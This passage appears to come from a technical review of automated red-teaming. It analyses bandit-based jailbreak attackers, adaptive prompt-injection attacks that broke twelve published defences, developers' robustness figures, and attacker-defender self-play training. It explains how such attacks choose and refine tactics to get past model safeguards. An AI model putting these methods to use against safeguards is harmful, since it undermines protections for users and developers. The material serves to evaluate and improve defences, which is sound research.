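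With 104 requests, the margin of error on the difference between two of these rates is about 14 percentage points, but comparing the versions request by request would narrow it. Thirteen extra successes therefore suggest a gain, while three are not evidence of one. Ziakas and colleagues ran the ablation only with one attempt per request, although their best results come from ten. They do not report the natural baseline for ten attempts, which is to try each of the ten styles once.

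They did compare two bandit rules at both budgets, on six models.

| Target | ASR@1, epsilon-greedy | ASR@1, UCB | ASR@10, epsilon-greedy | ASR@10, UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 71.2% | 63.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4% | 33.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 30.8% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2% | 24.0% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
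| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 29.8% | 85.6% | 93.3% |

With one attempt per request, epsilon-greedy did better than UCB on five of the six models. The bandit then has only 104 attempts, or about ten per style. With c = √2, UCB's exploration bonus for a style with ten attempts is still about 0.95 at the end of the test, so large that UCB spreads its attempts almost evenly. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 uses the style with the best results so far 91% of the time, so it benefits at once if that style is good.

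With ten attempts per request, UCB did better than epsilon-greedy on three models and worse on one. The attacker has more results to learn from and needs only one success per request. Epsilon-greedy makes about nine of its ten attempts in the same style, which wastes most of them if that style doesn't suit the request, while UCB tries several styles. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, epsilon-greedy made 76% of its attempts in one style, and UCB made no more than 17% in any.

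Trying more varied styles doesn't always work better at ten attempts, however. On 200 requests from HarmBench, epsilon-greedy led UCB on five of six models. Most leads were tiny, but on Llama 2 13B it scored 67.5% to UCB's 51%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the best style is the better policy when that style beats the others on most requests. In the AdvBench results, none of the gaps between the two rules is outside its margin of error, so the explanation above fits the pattern but has little evidence behind it.

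Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit as a diagnostic tool, arguing that the styles it selects most show where a model is vulnerable. But in their results, the two rules agreed on the most-used style for only one of the four models analysed, Llama 3.1 8B. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy made 71% of its attempts in uncommon dialects, while UCB used historical scenarios most. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang most, while UCB used it hardly more than its least-used styles. How often a bandit uses a style depends on which styles happened to work early on as well as on the model, so each style's success rate, reported with its number of attempts, is a better guide to the model's vulnerabilities.

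### Choosing among millions of combinations

An attacker can try every style on a list of ten. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger set, taken from an earlier method called WildTeaming. WildTeaming picks a harmful request and some jailbreak tactics at random from a collection of 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. It then asks an attacker model to combine them into a prompt. One request and two tactics can combine in almost nine trillion ways. Most of the experiments used one tactic, which leaves 672 million combinations.

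Separate counts for each arm are useless at this scale, because the attacker will almost never try the same combination twice. Zymet and colleagues use neural Thompson sampling, which predicts a combination's success from the meaning of its parts. Each trial has five steps:

1. The system draws 500 combinations at random as candidates.
2. A text encoder turns each request and each tactic into a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. The system compresses each list to ten numbers, so a request with one tactic becomes 20.
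3. A small neural network with 2,201 weights predicts a success rate for each candidate. The system also calculates how uncertain each prediction is, draws a random score around it, and picks the candidate with the highest score.
4. The attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, writes a prompt from the chosen combination. The defender answers, and Llama Guard 2 judges the answer.
5. The network updates its weights to fit all the verdicts so far. If the attack succeeded, the system removes that exact combination from later draws, so the bandit can't raise its score by repeating it.

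This works like ordinary Thompson sampling, except that it uses a normal distribution instead of a Beta distribution and uses results from one candidate to predict others. A success with one fictional framing raises the predictions for similar framings the attacker has never tried.

The uncertainty in step 3 comes from the network itself. For a given candidate, let gⱼ be the amount by which the prediction would change if weight j changed slightly. The variance of the random score is then

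σ² = λ Σⱼ gⱼ² / Uⱼ

where Uⱼ starts at λ and grows by gⱼ² for the chosen candidate after every trial. Uⱼ therefore records how much past trials have tested weight j. A candidate unlike anything tried before depends on weights that past trials have barely tested, so its variance is high and it has a better chance of a high draw.

The constant λ controls how long the attacker keeps exploring. Uⱼ starts equal to λ, so λ cancels out and the first draws are equally wide whatever its value, but later draws narrow faster when λ is smaller. Once past trials have added 1 to Uⱼ, that weight's contribution to the variance has fallen by half if λ = 1 and by 99% if λ = 0.01. Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious bandit with λ = 1 and an aggressive one, whose λ was 0.1 against Mistral 7B and 0.01 against the Llama models. Each attacker had 10,000 trials per target.

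| Target | Random combination | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

With 10,000 trials, chance explains at most one or two percentage points of these differences, although the bandit might settle on other combinations in another run. The proportional gain was largest against the most resistant model, Llama 3 70B, where the aggressive bandit found 4,500 successful attacks and random combination found 876. On Mistral 7B, the aggressive bandit found slightly more than twice as many as random combination.

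Part of this gain has little to do with attack technique. The bandit chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its ASR by asking for things the defender is more likely to provide. As it learned, the aggressive bandit narrowed its range of requests but hardly changed its range of tactics, and its successes against Llama 3 70B leaned towards medical and health topics. Zymet and colleagues infer that the defenders' safeguards target certain kinds of request more than certain kinds of tactic. Some successes were also mild. In one published example, the defender agreed that regular exercise could replace therapy. Finding a model's weak topics is useful to its developer, but an attacker that picks its own requests will score higher than one that has to work through a fixed list.

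In a second experiment, Zymet and colleagues first trained the aggressive bandit for 10,000 trials on the WildTeaming collection. They then gave it 400 HarmBench requests, one at a time, with up to 150 attempts each, and let it choose only the tactic. It succeeded at least once on every request against Mistral 7B and on 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The strongest competing attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, which invents tactics and stores the ones that work, succeeded on 97.6% against Mistral and 67.2% against Llama.

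This comparison gives little evidence about the value of choosing tactics. Zymet and colleagues took the rivals' scores from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper instead of running the attacks themselves, and they did not report how random tactics would do with the same 150 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success on every request, an attack would also reach 93.4% in 150 attempts. Random combination had succeeded 8.8% of the time against the same model, although with a different judge and with requests that changed from trial to trial. Random tactics might therefore have come close to the bandit's score, unless many HarmBench requests were much harder than average.

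The ablations suggest that the choice of bandit rule matters less than the information the bandit gets. Against Mistral 7B, an aggressive bandit with λ = 0.01 was succeeding on about 78% of attempts by the end of its run, and a UCB version on about 75%. Adding a second hidden layer to the network did not help, and neither did considering 1,000 or 1,500 candidates per trial instead of 500. The text encoder mattered more. The bandit learned faster with an encoder trained to place texts with similar meanings close together than with BERT, an older language model without that training. It also learned faster when each text was represented by 10 numbers instead of 50, presumably because fewer inputs allow a smaller network, which needs fewer results to train.

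### Seventy published jailbreaks

Someone with no expertise could use a bandit to pick from jailbreaks that others have published. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 jailbreaks as arms and 15 open-weight models as targets, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The bandit learned on 9,036 harmful requests, and the evaluation used 1,239 others, with one attempt per request. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, judged the answers.

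Trying all 70 jailbreaks on each of the 9,036 training requests would take about 632,000 queries per target. The bandit tries only one jailbreak per request, so it makes 9,036 queries, or about 129 per jailbreak. After training, it can either stop learning or keep learning on the new requests. Shukla and colleagues tested EXP3, which starts by choosing uniformly among the jailbreaks, and LinUCB, a contextual version of UCB that predicts each jailbreak's success as a weighted sum of features of the request. They also set each model to always give its most likely answer. This fixes every jailbreak's result on every request in advance, which is the case EXP3's guarantee covers.

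Shukla and colleagues report average success rates of up to 97% across the 15 models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the attack raised ASR by around 40% over the jailbreaks that were strongest on average across all the models. This baseline is tougher than uniform choice, and the comparison shows how much an attacker gains by fitting its choice to one defender. The result suggests that the best jailbreak for a particular model can be quite different from the one that works best on average. The request mattered here too, as requests in technical language had an ASR 11% higher on average even without a jailbreak.

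Bandits can also choose the steps within a conversation. *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models via Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Context Switching* (Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an attacker. As Ziakas and colleagues describe it, the arms are categories of query that change the context of the conversation, and the bandit learns which of them gradually weaken the defender's safeguards. The bandit model fits this attack less well than it fits the other designs, because the effect of a query depends on the ones before it. A category may work well as the third step but have no effect as the first, and a single success rate per arm cannot represent that difference.

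### When choosing pays

The contrast between Claude and Llama in the simulations by Horal and colleagues is about what one would expect from the gaps between the strategies' success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two strategies at the usual 5% significance level, an attacker needs about 20 attempts with each if they succeed 65% and 25% of the time. If they succeed 85% and 80% of the time, it needs about 900 with each. The probing stage gave each strategy 28 or 29 conversations, which is enough for the first case but far too few for the second. Missing the smaller gap also matters little, because choosing the better strategy would add only five successes per hundred attempts.

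A planner has more to gain from choosing among strategies when the defender resists most of them, as long as at least one works often enough for the planner to notice. A strategy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has only about a one in four chance of succeeding at all in 28 attempts. A planner with seven such strategies would see almost nothing but failures and have little to base its choices on. The bandit built by Zymet and colleagues could still learn against a model on which random attacks worked 8.8% of the time, because 10,000 trials gave it thousands of successes and each success also informed its predictions about similar combinations. Against the hardened defenders in the Amazon competition, Horal and colleagues' success rate fell to 34.9% and later to 12.3%, but they did not run a round-robin attacker for comparison, so the planner's contribution is unknown.

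A rule for choosing which jailbreaks to try also becomes more valuable as the list gets longer, because an attacker with 70 jailbreaks, or several hundred million combinations, has to leave most of them out on any one request. This fits the results. The largest proportional gain came from the longest list, and the clearest gain from a short list was on Claude, where the strategies differed most.

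Nearly all the named targets are old. The Llama, Mistral, Claude and GPT models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the gpt-oss models from August 2025. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked newer systems, including Gemini 3 Flash, in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose how to alter a question and its image, and they report that it finds failures more efficiently than a simpler search. However, they looked for false statements about images and facts, not answers to requests the model should refuse. For refusals, the published gains from choosing among strategies come mostly from models on which many known strategies still worked. On a model that blocks nearly all of them, choosing could help much more if one strategy on a long list still succeeds, but it would not help if none does.

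## Adaptive attackers compared with fixed suites

A bandit can only choose from a fixed list of strategies. Other adaptive attackers write new attacks, so they test more directly whether a fixed suite misses failures. In most published comparisons, the strongest of these attackers succeed far more often than fixed prompts. They usually also get many more attempts, and in one study they got easier cases, so part of their advantage may not come from learning.

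### How an attacker writes new attacks

Nasr and colleagues built four versions of the loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating.

GCG, the gradient attack used by Nasr and colleagues, needs access to the defended model's weights. It estimates how changing each piece of the prompt would affect the probability of a harmful answer, tries the most promising replacements and keeps the best one. The estimates are rough because text changes in whole words or fragments of words. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used GCG against only one defence.

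Their reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write attack prompts. In each session, the model proposes a prompt, receives the defender's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 sessions on each case, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of prompt that scored well. The attacker therefore adapts within a session by using earlier results, and between sessions as its weights change.

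The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and doesn't update the attacker's weights. At each step, it gives Gemini 2.5 Pro some of these attempts, with their scores, and Gemini writes new candidates. The pool is a grid that groups attempts by length and by how much they differ from one another. Only the best attempt in each cell is kept, so one successful type of attack can't fill the pool. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10 and explains the rating, because with a yes-or-no score the search would be little better than random until an attempt worked. The search stops after 800 queries.

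To test human attackers, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants entered a text, saw the defender's response and revised the text. Shorter successful texts earned more points, which gave participants a reason to continue after their first success.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues used these attacks on 12 published defences. Two are meant to stop jailbreaks and ten to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent will read while doing a legitimate task for a user. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instructions. Some defences reword the agent's prompt to mark untrusted text, some train the model on examples of attacks, and others add a filter or rely on information hidden from the attacker.

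Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that reword the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request. The lowest success rate for adaptive attacks was 71%, against a filter called PIGuard.

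The most useful results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work such as handling messages or arranging travel. Nasr and colleagues ran one fixed attack template and their search attack on 80 of its test cases. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the four models they tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
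|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no defence (the top row), the fixed template succeeded on only 30% of cases against Gemini and none against GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded on 100% and 75% respectively. The template was therefore weak even without a defence, which explains much of the gap in the other rows.

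The headline figures for the two prompting defences also depend on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of cases against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, rather than above 95%. The 1% figure was the template's success rate against Spotlighting on a version of Llama trained to resist injections. The template succeeded in only 5% of cases against that model without Spotlighting, so the low rate is mostly due to the training.

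On Gemini, the template's rates were far too low, but they put the defences in nearly the right order, with Model Armor the main exception. On GPT-5 Mini, the template scored zero throughout, so its results could not be used to rank the defences. PIGuard did best against the search on Gemini, but in AgentDojo tests without attacks, the agent completed 39% of its tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it.

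Nasr and colleagues fitted the attack to each defence and used several benchmarks, and they warn that the figures are not comparable across defences. They also put no limit on compute, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within a day should not count as secure in the way that good encryption does. That is a fair standard for someone claiming that a defence works, but a developer choosing between two imperfect defences would also want to know how hard each is to break. The number of queries the search needed when it succeeded gives some indication, with a median of 13 against undefended Gemini and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

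The study also left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Their design would have blocked most of the attacks, although Nasr and colleagues point out that they suit only a limited set of tasks. The results therefore cover defences that still let untrusted text influence what the agent does next.

Human attackers did better than the search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. Each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%. But up to about 500 people tried each scenario, and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

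The contest also shows that an ASR over attempts can mislead when the attackers vary. In a challenge that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place. This is probably because the two versions drew different participants, or because some people kept resubmitting a text that worked, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

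### Whether the gap survives on the same cases

He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which tested seven prompt-injection defences on two small open models. They ran five fixed templates on 420 AgentDojo cases but six adaptive attacks on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful template against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were about 12% and 24%, a difference of 11.5 percentage points.

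The 40 cases were easier than the 420 because, for each model, He, Wang and colleagues picked cases on which at least one of six other fixed templates had already succeeded against the undefended model. An attacker who tried those six templates in turn would therefore have succeeded on all 40 cases against undefended Qwen, while the best adaptive attack succeeded on 57.5%. The selection guarantees the templates' 100% success rate, so the comparison is not evidence that templates are better, but it shows how much the choice of cases can affect the results.

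The published fixed-attack rates cover only the full 420 cases, but they allow a rough estimate for the 40. The estimate assumes that a template would work on all 40 cases without a defence, and that each defence stops the same share of the template's successes on the 40 as on the full 420. The template's rate on the 40 cases is then its published rate with the defence divided by its published rate without one. The first assumption favours the templates, since few would work on all 40 cases. The table applies this estimate to Qwen, using whichever template gives the highest result.

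| Defence | Best template, 420 cases | Best template, generous estimate for the 40 | Best adaptive attack, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 68% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 74% | 57.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 84% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 18% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 14% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 22% | 50.0% |

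The gap for PIGuard would very likely remain if the attacks were compared on the same cases, although the best template's 24 successes against it could in principle all have been among the 40 cases. The gap for MELON would probably remain too. For MetaSecAlign, the difference between 18% and 25% is only three cases. For the other four defences, the choice of cases could explain the whole gap.

The gap is most robust for defences that stopped nearly all the fixed templates. This fits He, Wang and colleagues' explanation that these defences check whether a text resembles known injections instead of whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. If so, an attacker that can reword its instructions has an advantage over any fixed template.

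Adaptation alone did not make an attack strong. On undefended Qwen, the six adaptive attacks averaged 32.1% and the five fixed templates averaged 33.3%, even though the adaptive attacks had the easier cases. The weakest adaptive attack, a reinforcement-learning attacker with 80 queries per case, scored 17.5%. The strongest, a search modelled on Nasr and colleagues' with 200 queries per case, scored 57.5%. A developer who had tried only the reinforcement-learning attacker might have concluded that fixed templates were the harder test.

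### A tailored attack that was too weak

JBShield is a jailbreak defence that checks the model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful content and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt when both are strong enough. Its developers reported that no GCG-based attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B, even after they modified the attack to interfere with both signals.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a better attack using full access to the model. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the configuration where it worked best. Against the complete system, which adds a step to correct the model's response, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples did not stop the attack.

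The successful attack was the last of three versions, each designed to fix the weaknesses of the one before. Simpler variations on GCG had failed to beat JBShield consistently. If Derya and Sunar had stopped there, they might have confirmed the original result. When an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be poor, and we can't tell which from the ASR alone. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that an evaluation can at most fail to break a defence.

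Derya and Sunar also proposed a defence and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much compute. He, Wang and colleagues tested a new defence against their six adaptive attacks, the best of which reached 7.5% on Qwen. Both results are better evidence than a low score on old prompts. But in each case the defence's designers also ran the attacks, and JBShield's history is a reason to wait for others to attack these defences too.

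### Learning and repetition

Repetition alone can produce a high ASR@k. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 64% of the time. The figure is lower when cases differ in difficulty. If attempts succeed 10% of the time on half the cases and never on the rest, the average is still 5%, but at least one of 20 attempts succeeds on only 44% of cases.

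Developers' results follow this second pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, 10 and 100 attempts, which VentureBeat says come from coding environments. A later VentureBeat article gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The last column of the table shows the success rates that independent attempts would achieve if every case were equally difficult.

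| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Independent attempts, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

Every observed success rate is lower than independent attempts would produce. For Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached about 79%, while the actual attacker needed 200. The attackers may still have learned something, since differences in difficulty could have hidden it, but learning is not needed to explain these figures. VentureBeat describes the Opus 4.5 test as a series of adaptive campaigns, while The Decoder describes it as a benchmark of very strong attacks, and a success rate by number of attempts is consistent with either description.

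The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. According to the VentureBeat article on Opus 4.6, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt on the graphical interface, but never in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

A zero success rate on a fixed test is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose that a randomly worded attack has a 1% chance of success on each case. If one such attack were tried on each of 80 cases, there would be a 45% chance that all of them failed. But an attacker that made 800 independent attempts on a single case would almost certainly succeed at least once. The zeros for GPT-5 Mini in the results of Nasr and colleagues are therefore compatible with an attacker succeeding simply by making many attempts.

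A tester could isolate the effect of learning by running the same attacker twice, on the same cases and with the same number of attempts, and withholding the defender's responses in one run. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor He, Wang and colleagues report such a control. The closest comparison is in *Fair ASR*. TAP, which learns from the defender's replies, led after five calls, but Best-of-N, a December 2024 method that doesn't learn from them, led after a hundred. This suggests that feedback helps most when attempts are scarce. But TAP also uses an attacker model to write its prompts, so its early lead may come partly from better-written prompts.

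Adaptive attackers show some direct signs of learning. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, a defence that relies on hidden information, the attacker's scores were low at first and rose sharply once it had found a few partly successful prompts. Its scores rose more gradually against other defences. Simply making more attempts would not have raised the average score of new ones.

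Nasr and colleagues' search attack, however, usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and its results varied considerably between runs. They expect that several parallel runs on each case would also give a high attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini. If they are right, the best use of a larger budget would be to repeat the search several times rather than extend it.

He, Wang and colleagues removed the randomness from the defender's answers, so an attacker gained nothing by sending the same prompt again. An attacker could still succeed through random rewording. The adaptive attackers also had far more attempts than the templates. The four attacks whose limits are given as query counts were allowed between 80 and 260 queries per case.

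The effect of knowing the defence is easier to isolate, and Nasr and colleagues did so in one test. On Llama 3.3 70B, their search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases with no information about the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of the MELON paper and code. Knowing the defence therefore raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most of the successes did not depend on it.

None of these comparisons controls for attempts, compute and knowledge of the defence together. *Fair ASR* equalises calls to the defender but not the attacker's compute, and it tested no added defence that the attacker could know about. Nasr and colleagues used the same cases for both attacks but allowed the template one attempt and the search up to 800. In the study by He, Wang and colleagues, the cases differ as well. Derya and Sunar report the extra compute that their attack on the new defence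 needed, which few others do.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics, and separate tests with adaptive attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach after each answer. Both test the model without the additional safeguards that protect the public product.

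The fixed prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that older models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to defeat them, so the fixed set probably exaggerates Astra's improvement. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data for Astra, so it is less likely that Astra did well only because it had trained on similar prompts. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

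For the adaptive test, OpenAI reports results by number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This success rate is the complement of ASR@k. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This result is stronger evidence of improvement than the fixed set provides, because the attackers could respond to Astra's weaknesses.

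OpenAI's prompt-injection results use a different measure, the share of individual queries that the model resists. For attacks hidden in outside material, this share rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. A per-query average is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. If each query had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 queries would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

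OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they scored too well for the tests to be informative. OpenAI's earlier models were nevertheless highly vulnerable to prompt injections from an automated attacker the company had trained. OpenAI has since retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturate them.

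Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives prompt-injection results for one attempt and for 15. In the passage quoted by Schneier on Security, the attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

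OpenAI's 99.79% and Anthropic's 2.0% aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries by its own attacker, while Anthropic's is a success rate over 15 attempts on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company. Safeguards can also change the result. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

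## Training attacker and defender against each other

In self-play, the attacker and defender both learn, whereas in the comparisons so far only the attacker adapted. The main purpose of self-play is to produce a safer defender.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*). They proved a theorem about what such training should lead to. Other researchers have since disputed the theorem and the use of one model for both roles.

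### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round starts with a seed, a plainly worded request from the public collection WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and the rest are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model receives the attacker's instructions and rewrites the seed, aiming to disguise a harmful request without changing its purpose or to make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The same model then receives the defender's instructions and answers the rewritten prompt. In each role it reasons before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning. Half of the seeds skip the rewriting and go straight to the defender, so that it also trains on plain requests.

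The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The table sets both amounts to 1 for illustration.

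| Prompt | Defender's answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful and harmless | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total. If every seed were harmful, the defender could earn 2 in every round by refusing everything, and it would have no reason to learn anything else. With half the seeds harmless, refusing everything earns an average of 1, and the attacker can win by provoking the defender into refusing a harmless request.

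Two more rewards are separate from this contest. The attacker and defender each earn one for following the required format, and the attacker earns another if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed prompt.

The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It computes the average separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical. With a joint average, if the defender usually won, nearly all its outputs would score above average and nearly all attacks below it, including the best ones. They also mix in 30,000 of the model's own answers to harmless prompts to preserve its conversational ability. A full run takes two to four hours on four H200 GPUs.

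### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns a simplified game with one reward, r(x, y), for each pair of prompt x and answer y. The reward is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe, and a refusal always earns exactly 0. The attacker A chooses prompts to minimise the defender's average reward, and the defender D chooses answers to maximise it:

min_A max_D E[r(x, y)]

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The proof takes three steps:

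1. A defender that always refuses earns 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching to that strategy, so its average reward, V, is already at least 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending one particular prompt every time. At equilibrium this can't push the defender's reward below V, whichever prompt the attacker picks.
3. The defender therefore earns at least 0 on every possible prompt. An unsafe answer would earn −1, so its answer to every prompt is safe.

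The last step, like the full proof, assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, as Self-RedTeam does in training. For such a defender, the argument limits only the average reward on each prompt. If V is 0, up to half of the defender's answers to some prompt could be unsafe, as long as the rest earned the maximum reward of 1.

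This can happen only on prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because on any other prompt the defender could raise its average payoff by replacing unsafe answers with refusals. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) rule it out with a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those it never receives. Their theorem covers every answer the defender might give. The stricter condition is also harder to reach by training, since the defender receives no training on prompts the attacker doesn't send.

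Safety here means whatever the reward model scores as safe, so a harmful answer that the judge misses doesn't violate the theorem.

The training rewards also differ from those in the simplified game. A refusal earns 2 or 0 in the table above, depending on the prompt, and the rewards for format and faithful rewriting aren't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat those extra rewards as approximate constraints on which attackers and defenders are allowed. One constraint forbids the defender from refusing harmless prompts, which rules out the always-refusing defender that the proof depends on.

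The proof can be repaired by comparing the equilibrium defender with one that refuses every prompt the judge considers harmful and answers the rest helpfully. If such a defender is possible, it earns a reward of 2 on every prompt in the table. Ignoring the extra rewards, the equilibrium defender then cannot average below 2 on any prompt, and 2 is also the most it can earn. So all its answers must be harmless, and it must not refuse harmless prompts. The rewards used in training therefore support a stronger conclusion than the published theorem.

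Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither version shows that training will reach an equilibrium. They report that the share of harmless answers approached 100% during training, but this shows only that the defender was beating its current attacker. Other attackers still beat the finished models quite often.

### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 11 fixed benchmarks and three adaptive ones. One model was a version of Llama with its refusals deliberately removed. The table gives results before and after training. The first two columns of results give the ASR on fixed jailbreak prompts. The last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered and how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a GPT-4-class model in ordinary conversation.

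| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | HarmBench ASR | Harmless prompts answered | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
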